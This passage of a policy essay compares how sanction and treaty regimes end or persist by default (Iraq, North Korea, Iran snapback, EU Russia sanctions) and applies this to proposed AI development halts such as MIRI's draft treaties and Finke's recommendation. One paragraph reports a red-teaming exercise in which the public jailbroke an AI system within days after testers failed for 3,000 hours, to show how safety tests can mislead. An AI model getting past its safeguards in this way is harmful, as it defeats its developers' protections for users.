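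The reverse veto also made the embargo less effective at changing Iraq's behaviour. If Washington was going to block the end of the sanctions regardless, Iraq gained little by cooperating with inspectors. Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998, but it had concealed a great deal before then, so American policy wasn't the only reason for the breakdown. The American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks of chemical weapons in 1991, 12 years before the embargo ended.

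In December 1999, the UN Security Council offered to suspend civilian sanctions on Iraq if it cooperated with a new inspection body. Each suspension would end after 120 days unless the Council renewed it. The United States could therefore have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal, which made the offer safer for the United States but less attractive to Iraq. Russia, France and China abstained from the vote on the offer. Iraq refused the terms, so no suspension took effect.

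Other countries had started to ignore the embargo by then. Iraq sold oil outside UN control through Jordan, Turkey and Syria, and from 2000 Russian and French flights landed in Baghdad without waiting for the sanctions committee's approval. The reverse veto kept the embargo legally binding for nearly 13 years, but could not make Iraq's neighbours enforce it.

After the 2003 invasion, the United States needed the Council to lift the embargo so that Iraq could sell oil freely. Russia and France could block this with the reverse veto, and Russia at first insisted that UN inspectors certify Iraq's disarmament. The Council ended the civilian sanctions on 22 May without that certification, after the United States accepted a larger role for the UN in Iraq and a six-month wind-down of the UN's oil-for-food programme. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Syria did not take part.

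### End dates for later sanctions

Several Council members drew the lesson that sanctions should have end dates. In May 2000, the Council put a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. It let the embargo expire the following year, after the two countries had signed a peace agreement. The ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, adopted in July 2000 for 18 months, ended in 2003 after two extensions. No permanent member had to consent to ending either measure.

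But the Council did not use end dates consistently. The sanctions it imposed on the Taliban in December 2000 had a 12-month term. In January 2002, four months after the attacks on New York and Washington, it replaced them with measures that would continue after a review unless the Council changed them. The first sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes, both imposed in 2006, also had no end date. The permanent members seem to have accepted the reverse veto when they considered a threat serious and lasting.

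An end date also shifts the veto's power from permanent members that support the sanctions to those that oppose them, without reducing it. Caron's clause would have reduced the power of both groups, but the Council has not regularly included it in its resolutions.

### Two Russian vetoes, in Mali and North Korea

Russia vetoed two sanctions renewals within seven months, and the results differed because the measures had different defaults. In 2017 the UN Security Council adopted sanctions against people who obstructed a peace agreement in Mali, and it renewed them each year along with the panel of experts that monitored them. By August 2023, Mali's military government wanted the sanctions to end and was employing fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Thirteen members supported renewal, but Russia vetoed it, and the travel bans, asset freezes and panel all expired.

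The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of their panel of experts had to be renewed each year. The Security Council created the panel in 2009, with eight members chosen by the secretary-general, to analyse how states were applying the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In 2024, Russia tried to use the renewal to obtain an end date for the sanctions themselves. The Council postponed a vote planned for 22 March to allow further talks, but the talks produced no revised text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

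On 28 March, 13 members voted to renew the panel, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, 2024), but the panel closed at the end of April. Western governments accused Russia of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons, which violated the sanctions and had been under investigation by the panel.

Russia had the same veto in both cases and faced a similar majority, but its veto ended the obligations in Mali and could end only the monitoring in North Korea. Few other comparisons isolate the effect of the default so well, although Russia might have hesitated to end the North Korean sanctions outright even if it could have. It had voted for them repeatedly, but CSIS's *Russia's Veto* describes its veto of the monitoring panel as the third step in a longer effort to undermine them.

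Supporters of the panel partly worked around the veto. In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team outside the UN, and it published its first report the following May. But the team doesn't report to the Council, and Russia and China can dismiss its findings as one-sided.

The same mismatch could occur in an AI halt. If the halt continued by default but its inspectors had a one-year mandate, a state that wanted to cheat could refuse to renew the mandate and remain a party in good standing. Losing the inspectors could do more damage than it did in North Korea, because a forbidden training run is hard to recognise from outside a data centre.

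### Six-monthly renewals in the European Union

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, first adopted in 2014, expire every six months unless all member states agree to extend them. Separate sanctions on individuals and companies have their own six-month cycle. As of the end of 2025, the EU had renewed both every time through more than ten years of argument, even though any one of the 27 governments could have ended them by refusing.

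Hungary used these deadlines to obtain concessions. In January 2025, it delayed the extension of the economic sanctions until four days before they were due to expire. It wanted help after Russian gas deliveries through Ukraine ended, and it settled for a European Commission statement on energy security. In March, it refused to renew the list of about 2,400 sanctioned people and organisations unless the EU removed several names. The governments agreed a day before the deadline and dropped a few people, including the businessman Moshe Kantor and Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev.

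Hungary gained little for a government that could have ended the sanctions altogether. It depended on EU money and on its partners' goodwill in many other negotiations, so letting the sanctions lapse would have harmed its own interests. A veto threat gives a government leverage only to the extent that others believe it. The other governments could concede a few names or a statement without much loss, but they could not give up the sanctions.

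The risk became much more serious in late 2025, when the EU was considering a "reparations loan" to Ukraine that would draw on the frozen assets of Russia's central bank. The EU had immobilised these assets, worth about 210 billion euros, in 2022 under the ordinary sanctions. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that if a single government vetoed a later renewal, the assets would have to go back to Russia and the loan would lose its backing. Belgium, where most of the money is held, was particularly worried about having to repay it.

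On 12 December 2025, the EU removed the Russian central bank's assets from the six-month renewal cycle. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant for economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population. The assets would stay immobilised for as long as needed, according to Dawn's *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets* (2025). Hungary and Slovakia could no longer release the money by blocking a renewal, as NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025) noted. Both governments opposed the change.

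The decision changed both the default outcome and the majority required. Before it, one government could release the assets by refusing to renew the freeze. Releasing them now requires a proposal from the European Commission and a qualified majority of governments. The other sanctions on Russia stayed on the six-month renewal cycle, so Hungary kept its leverage over those.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU was entitled to do this. A contribution to Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is a foreign-policy measure and exceeds the EU's powers under Article 122. If a court agreed, the freeze could lose its legal basis and the money would again be at risk. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) calls the freeze bold but warns of legal challenges. SIEPS, the Swedish institute that published Kreilinger's analysis, adds that governments that strongly opposed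 the freeze might block future decisions that do require unanimity.

At a summit a week later, EU leaders failed to agree on using the Russian assets directly for the loan and decided to fund it by borrowing 90 billion euros on the markets instead. The clearest lesson is therefore only about the freeze. A majority that had tolerated a lapse rule for years replaced it within days when the consequences of an accidental lapse became too serious. It could do this because EU law offered another legal basis with a lower voting threshold. States in an AI halt would usually have no such alternative unless they wrote one into the treaty.

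### Iran's sunset and snapback

In negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran wanted UN sanctions to end if it limited its nuclear programme. The Western powers wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises, but expected Russia or China to veto new ones. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Security Council would vote on whether to continue Iran's relief from sanctions, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. The Associated Press' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions ahead of deadline* (2025) describes the mechanism as "designed to be veto-proof".

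The Council adopted the arrangement unanimously in July 2015 as Resolution 2231. Its restoration procedure, known as *snapback*, had three steps:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
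3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the United States, Britain or France could complain about Iran and then veto the resolution needed to keep sanctions lifted. Germany could also complain, but it had no veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, because their return required no decision. Russia accepted this arrangement, which suggests how much it wanted the deal.

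In exchange, the resolution would terminate on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, and the Council would remove Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda, unless the old sanctions had returned first. If no participant had complained by then, the power to complain would lapse. Delay therefore helped Iran until a participant sent a notification, after which it helped the complaining state.

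In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council said the United States could not trigger snapback because it was no longer a participant in the deal. The Council's presidents took no action on the American notice, and in 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim that sanctions had returned. Although no state could veto snapback, the procedure still depended on agreement about who was entitled to start it.

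Britain, France and Germany remained in the deal. In the summer of 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, they offered to postpone the October end date if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained what had happened to its enriched uranium, and returned to serious negotiations. They triggered snapback on 28 August. They could have waited at most another three weeks, because the 30 days had to finish before 18 October.

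The threat of restored sanctions led Iran to make one concession. On 9 September, it signed an agreement with the Agency in Cairo on inspections, including at the sites that had been attacked. The three European governments wanted actual access and an account of the uranium before they would withdraw the threat. A French diplomat later said that Iran had still not been open about where 450 kilograms of it was.

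South Korea held the Council's presidency in September and submitted the draft that would have kept the sanctions relief. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it on 19 September. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to Mishra (2025). The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, also attributed the failure to the shortage of votes rather than to a veto.

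According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the American representative explained that the sanctions that had applied before 2015 would return on 27 September unless the Council took other action before the 30 days ended. Britain's representative said that adopting the draft would have permanently ended six earlier resolutions. Her government preferred a negotiated extension, but it could reject any offer it disliked and the sanctions would return by default.

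Russia and China then proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, to 18 April 2026, with a possible further extension. France opposed this because Iran had not agreed to substantive negotiations. Sierra Leone's delegate wanted concrete steps with dates, and Slovenia's wanted precise conditions. On 26 September, the Council rejected the proposal by the same 4 votes to 9, with the same two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. New York time the next day.

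### The sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

The procedure worked as its designers intended, but Russia and China rejected the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative said on 26 September. In his view, Resolution 2231 would end on 18 October, as scheduled. The Council's members therefore disagreed about whether the resolution's clause restoring sanctions or its clause ending them had taken effect. Iran considered the complaint void, and in November it cancelled the Cairo agreement.

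The old sanctions returned without a new decision, along with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. But enforcing them through the Council required several decisions, and Russia and China blocked the choice of a chair for the committee. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* reports that they even objected to holding the debate at a meeting in March 2026. They could not veto that procedural vote, and lost it 11 to 2, with two abstentions.

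The panel never started work because the Council appoints its members by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*) and could not agree on them. In April 2026, Russia and China rejected eight candidates the UN secretariat had proposed, according to diplomats cited in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026).

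The mandate of the UN panel of experts on Iran sanctions was due to end on 26 September 2026. Nine days earlier, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend it for another year, although 11 Security Council members voted in favour. The Russian delegation argued that the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme when Resolution 2231 expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, the British government replied that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member but acknowledged that the panel would no longer operate.

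As with North Korea, the United States is looking for another way to monitor sanctions on Iran. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (The National, 2026) reports that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, promised an independent panel of several countries. He also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The restored arms embargo forbids such transfers, but Russia has refused to recognise it.

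Snapback thus gave the Western governments a legal position that no Russian or Chinese vote could reverse. Lifting the restored sanctions would again require a resolution without a veto. But the Western governments could not compel Russia or China to apply the sanctions, and the dispute made it easier for both to justify not doing so. Iran's behaviour did not improve either. By July 2026, the Agency could no longer fully monitor the country's nuclear programme. The June 2025 attacks had disrupted inspections before the sanctions returned, so it is impossible to say how much of this loss snapback caused.

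### Who controls what the default is supposed to protect

In each of these disputes, the group that could block a decision got the legal result set by the default. That result's practical effect depended on who had to carry it out. The central bank's assets were in Belgium and other EU countries, controlled by governments and companies that obey EU law, so the new default immediately kept the money in place. The whaling moratorium relied on whaling countries to keep their own ships in port, and the sanctions on Iraq and Iran relied on enforcement by states that had come to oppose them.

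Governments block decisions less often than these cases suggest, because the cases drew attention only through serious disputes. The Council renews many sanctions and panels each year without a veto, and the EU renewed its sanctions on Russia by unanimous vote for more than ten years. A state that blocks a decision may lose money, goodwill or influence over other matters, and Hungary's modest demands suggest that it knew this.

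In an AI halt, the states with the most advanced data centres would control the equipment needed for a forbidden training run. Under a persistence rule, any of them that started one would have to withdraw from the treaty or openly break it. Other governments could impose their own sanctions or restrict the supply of chips, but they could not switch off the data centres by winning a vote. The rule would therefore protect them only if the leading developers expected to lose more than they gained from an open breach.

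## How long would the proposed AI halts last, and what happens at the end?

Published proposals for an AI halt range from six months to no end date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has published the most detailed ones, two draft treaties with articles on revision, withdrawal and duration. Finke makes a recommendation in a single paragraph. The others include open letters, a scenario and an American bill.

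### Where the proposed lengths come from

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", according to Nautilus. The letter set a minimum but no end date, and no leading developer paused. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) for 20 years. The 20 years were a target for how long the plan's barriers should hold, not an expiry date.

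MIRI's drafts set no length for the halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to prepare for one that could last decades. They expect governments to want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

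In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but are impractical for training a new one. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the pause would last "maybe 10 years". In an opinion piece, he, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician William Fithian wrote that it could continue for "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The piece appeared in Mint and, in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Their figure is an estimate of how long governments could keep the pause working, not a term after which it would expire. The piece doesn't name a body that would decide to end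 the pause.

A halt that limits computation gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. But according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². At the historical rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

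A growing supply of chips can undermine a halt as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in Plan A, part of the *AI 2040* scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres during the pause, but total computing power keeps growing even if both countries comply. The longer the pause lasts, therefore, the less time a secret project needs to catch up with the frozen frontier.

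Suppose a project would need a year to catch up if it started in 2035. If its supply of chips doubled every year, and doubling the chips halved the time needed, it would need about 11 days if it started in 2040. Real training would not speed up so neatly, but a five-year pause could still be much less stable at its end than at its beginning. The hardwired pause would reverse this trend, because fewer chips capable of training would remain each year.

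### Halts that end when a condition is met

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The ban would stay in place by default until both conditions were met, but the statement includes no test for either condition and doesn't specify who would decide. It also doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, which would matter if Americans and Chinese disagreed.

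Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat more specific conditions for lifting restrictions, including several years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the explanation of the draft agreement, not in its articles on revision and duration. Legally, then, the halt would continue until a body with the power to change it did so, whether before or after the conditions were met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

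Other proposals would keep a pause in place until governments had adopted safeguards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a pause as a stopgap until measures are ready that would allow training to resume. In the simplest of the group's four options, the American government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers, which would leave none for training.

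A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of new AI data centres until federal safeguards were in place. Developers could still train models in their existing data centres. Because it would be US law, Congress could repeal it without any other country's agreement.

With a stopgap of this kind, any delay in agreeing on the replacement prolongs the pause. That delay can be long. The International Whaling Commission, for example, has still not agreed on the inspection rules it wanted before allowing any catches.

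### What could count as proof that AI is safe enough?

Finke considers several ways a treaty could make ending the halt conditional on progress on safety. In one, a council of experts would estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and the parties would end the halt if lifting it made extinction substantially less likely. But governments might disagree with the experts about how much caution is appropriate, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. They would then see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

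A narrower question might be easier for experts to answer. The council could draw up a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that researchers must solve before the halt ends. Or a treaty could require a capable AI system to pass a test of resistance to misuse.

Finke describes an experiment that shows how a test of this kind can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Its developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If passing the original test had been the condition for ending a halt, training might have resumed because of a safeguard that soon failed.

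The absence of accidents would be even weaker evidence. Finke suggests that a long period without AI-related incidents could count in favour of loosening a halt, but points out that good behaviour by today's systems does not show that more powerful ones would behave well. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents deliberately. One public database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

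### How Finke scores the options

Finke rates seven ways of ending or loosening a halt against four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how well the condition reflects a real fall in risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability** is how easily the parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Sovereignty** is how much freedom governments keep, including a plausible way out.
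- **Precedent** is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
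| Progress in safety research and society's resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can check whether the date has passed. It scores low on accuracy because the halt would end on that date whether or not AI had become safer, and because developers who expect the halt to end can prepare for its end. Writing the conditions later has no score on either measure because both would depend on what the parties eventually wrote.

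Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but doesn't add up the scores. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If high counts as three points, medium as two and low as one, and the criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first among the six fully rated options, with nine points. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in safety and resilience comes first with 23 points, and the fixed time limit has 19, the same as having no condition at all.

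Some individual scores are also debatable. The absence of incidents scores high on verifiability, although the same paper notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. Fixed time limits score high on precedent, which seems generous because the battleship-building halt and New START both expired with no new limit on numbers.

### Five years, and then what?

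Finke recommends an agreement that combines a fixed term with conditions written later. The cap on training would apply from the start. Over the next five years, a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties were not yet sure which measures they needed and committed to research first. That convention set no binding limits on emissions, but Finke thinks AI develops too fast to leave training unrestricted in the meantime.

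The organisation could only propose the conditions, which would need the parties' approval. Finke hopes that this requirement would rule out conditions that are much too lax or much too strict, because some governments fear AI more than others. It could also produce a deadlock, in which case the parties "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

The recommendation doesn't settle what happens if the parties agree on neither extension nor termination. If half wanted to extend the halt after five years and half wanted to terminate it, the halt would probably end, because the recommendation begins by saying that the agreement "should end after 5 years". But a government that wanted the halt to continue could argue that it stays in force until the parties agree to terminate it, since they would have no need to agree to end it if it expired by itself. Lawyers had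 much the same argument about Article X.2 of the NPT.

It is also unclear whether the parties could extend the agreement more than once, or whether seven years is the maximum. The word "agree" suggests that every party must consent, although the paper also allows a version in which consent from a chosen subset is enough.

If the parties agree on conditions, the cap would presumably remain until those conditions were met, which could take far longer than five years. If they fail to agree, the agreement would probably lapse.

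### Who could loosen the halt in MIRI's drafts?

Both MIRI drafts have "unlimited duration" and provide for a review conference every three years. MIRI chose three years rather than the NPT's five because AI changes quickly. The drafts differ considerably on who could change the halt between conferences.

One of them, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would create a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote and no veto.

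Amending this version is very difficult because any single party can block a change. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, parties that don't reject it within 90 days count as accepting it.

But the council could change the limits on training computation by a simple majority, without an amendment. That would take eight votes if all 15 members voted, but could take as few as six if only the required ten were present. A majority could therefore loosen the halt even if the United States and China both objected.

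This power has some limits. The treaty's technical secretariat has to propose the change, and the council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the secretariat's director-general. "Fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article still require an amendment. Removing the computation limit would surely be fundamental, but it is much less clear whether raising it tenfold would be. The drafters made technical changes easier so that the rules could keep up with AI, and made amendments hard to pass to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. But the computation limit is the main restriction on training, so allowing the easier procedure to change it partly defeats that protection.

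In the text that MIRI published in November 2025, by contrast, the council initially consists of only the United States and China, which must both agree to any decision. They can add other members, but MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two countries. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees. The other parties can suggest amendments and receive an explanation of any that the council proposes, but they have no vote.

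The halt would continue unchanged unless the United States and China agreed to change it. Together they could apparently rewrite any part of it, including the article that gives it unlimited duration, so they could end the halt without any other state's consent. Under the web draft, by contrast, any party could block a formal end to the halt, but the United States and China could be outvoted on how strict it should be.

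The November text is ambiguous about routine changes to the computation limits. Under one article, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, only proposes changes, while under another it makes them subject to a council veto. In either case, the United States or China can block a change on its own. Either country can also block exceptions, which the technical body could grant for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work its director-general considers safe. Some of these exceptions could allow training above the normal limit.

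Raising the limit tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, would still not allow developers to repeat the largest past training runs. According to an estimate in MIRI's summary, about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. But training methods improve, so a later run of the same size could produce a much more capable model. Comparisons with old models can therefore make an increase look safer than it is.

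### Emergency limits that lapse after 30 days

Both drafts let the director-general change the computation limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Unlike the halt itself, which continues by default, an emergency change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

This could matter a great deal after a breakthrough in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If researchers made a similar discovery during a halt, the director-general could immediately cut the limit to about a seventh of its previous level. Under the November text, the United States or China could restore the old limit a month later by withholding approval, even if every other party wanted to keep the lower one. Under the web draft, the council would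 first seek consensus, but could approve the lower limit by majority vote if it had not reached consensus after 24 hours.

Under the November text, neither the United States nor China can loosen the halt alone, but either could still tighten it for medium-sized runs by refusing to approve them. Inspectors from both countries must give written approval for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts.

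### What a departing state would have to give up

Under both MIRI drafts, a party could leave on the usual ground of "extraordinary events", with 12 months' notice, but the other terms are much less usual. *Article XV* of the web draft requires the departing state to cooperate with inspectors to ensure that it cannot develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, and any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. To leave, the United States would therefore have to give up nearly every significant AI data centre on its territory.

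A state that left would still be subject to what the drafts call "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Other countries could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. MIRI acknowledges that its conditions for leaving go beyond any it could readily find in earlier treaties.

These terms may be better at preventing lawful withdrawals than at preventing violations. A government that wanted to resume training would have little reason to give notice of withdrawal, because it would lose its chips before it could legally use them. It could keep the chips by breaking the agreement. The drafters recognise that withdrawal would be hard to control, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

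*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests stronger safeguards, though the draft doesn't require them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or states could keep important equipment in third countries, which could seize it if the owner withdrew. These measures would give the other parties some control over the equipment, but each great power would have to let a rival disable some of its most valuable infrastructure.

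Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice and would not require it to surrender its chips. The state could therefore start a large training run as soon as the notice period ended.

Under the hardwired pause, even a state that left lawfully would need to find or build chips that could train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more if governments had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Their draft instead keeps the chips in monitored data centres so that people can continue to use AI, which shortens the breakout time. Inference-only chips are meant to allow that use without making it possible to train new models.

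But this protection would take years to build up, because manufacturers would have to replace the existing stock of chips. If the hardwired pause collapsed early, most of the old chips would still be available for training. The plan also relies on a reasonably complete count of chips at the start, since a country could otherwise keep a hidden reserve. It assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and that each can check that the other is doing so.

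### The terms compared

The table leaves out the 2023 letter and *A Narrow Path*, which are mainly of historical interest. A dash means the entry covers a scenario or outline rather than a legal clause.

| Proposal | Length | If the parties decide nothing | Who can loosen or end it | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's web draft | Unlimited | It continues | A council majority can change the limits, but amendments need every party | 12 months' notice and loss of AI chips |
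| MIRI's November 2025 text | Unlimited | It continues | The United States and China together | 12 months' notice and loss of AI chips |
| Finke's recommendation | Five years, with a possible two more | Unclear, but it probably ends | All parties, or a chosen subset | Four months' notice |
| Hardwired pause | About ten years or more | – | – | – |
| Plan A in *AI 2040* | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 | – | The United States and China | – |
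| Superintelligence Statement | Until both conditions are met | It continues | Nobody named | No clause |
| AI Futures Project's stopgap | Until measures for resuming training are ready | – | The American government | Not applicable |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Until federal safeguards are in place | It continues | The US Congress | Not applicable |

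## Who gains leverage in an AI halt under each rule?

Suppose 20 states have joined a halt, any decision about its future needs 14 votes, and the states split 11 to 9 in favour of continuing. Neither camp can reach 14, so the halt ends under a lapse rule and continues under a persistence rule.

The default also determines whose votes are worth winning. If the 20 states are ranked by how much they want the halt, with the keenest first, supporters trying to renew it under a lapse rule need the states ranked 12th to 14th. These states mildly oppose the halt and can ask for concessions in return for their votes. Under a persistence rule, opponents trying to lift the halt need the states ranked 7th to 11th, so the offers go to its less committed supporters.

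With a simple majority of 11 votes, the default matters only when there are ties or absences. If the treaty requires a majority of all parties, one absent supporter can end this halt under a lapse rule. If only the votes cast count, it would take two absent supporters to produce a tie.

Counting votes gives every state equal weight, although a few states do nearly all frontier training. Scher and colleagues account for this in their draft, which initially requires only the United States and China to agree. When two such powers negotiate, the outcome depends on how much each would lose if the talks failed.

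### How the fallback sets the price

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied public bodies, such as school boards, that put a single budget to local voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance. Assuming that the board wants the largest budget it can get, Romer and Rosenthal show that it can get more when this fallback is worse for the voters. Suppose a typical voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means a budget of 80, this voter accepts anything up to 120. If rejection means a budget of zero, which would close the schools, the same voter accepts anything up to 200.

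In Oregon, if voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the district fell back to an amount based on its 1916 spending, which was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this rule sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School boards differ from states, but evidence of what happens when only the fallback changes is rare.

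Suppose a halt needs two powers, A and B. A values the halt at 10 and its end at 0. B values the halt at 4 and its end at 3. Unlike Oregon's voters, both can make offers, and they can compensate each other with money, trade concessions or access to technology. Assume they split the gain from any deal equally.

Under a lapse rule, failed talks leave A with 0 and B with 3. Renewal is worth 14 to them together, so a deal brings a gain of 11, or 5.5 each. B should end up with 8.5. The halt gives B only 4, so A pays B the other 4.5. B gets this payment even though it prefers renewal to a lapse, because A has much more to lose.

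Under a persistence rule, the halt continues if talks fail, giving A a payoff of 10 and B a payoff of 4. B could threaten to leave, but leaving would give it at most 3, so A has no reason to believe the threat and B gains no concessions.

In general, the payment is half the difference between what A and B would each lose if the talks failed. Under the lapse rule, A would lose 10 and B would lose 1, so the payment is 4.5.

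### When B would rather leave

Suppose B now values the end of the halt at 7, perhaps because it has found a cheaper way to train models. Under a lapse rule, B would gain 3 if the talks failed, while A would still lose 10. The payment rises to 6.5, halfway between B's gain and A's loss.

Under a persistence rule, B's leverage depends on how much it would lose by leaving. If it would lose 2 through sanctions and reduced trade, it would have 5 outside the treaty, compared with 4 inside. Its threat to leave would then be credible, and its departure would end the halt for A as well, so B could extract 5.5. If it would lose 4, it would have only 3 outside and again could extract nothing.

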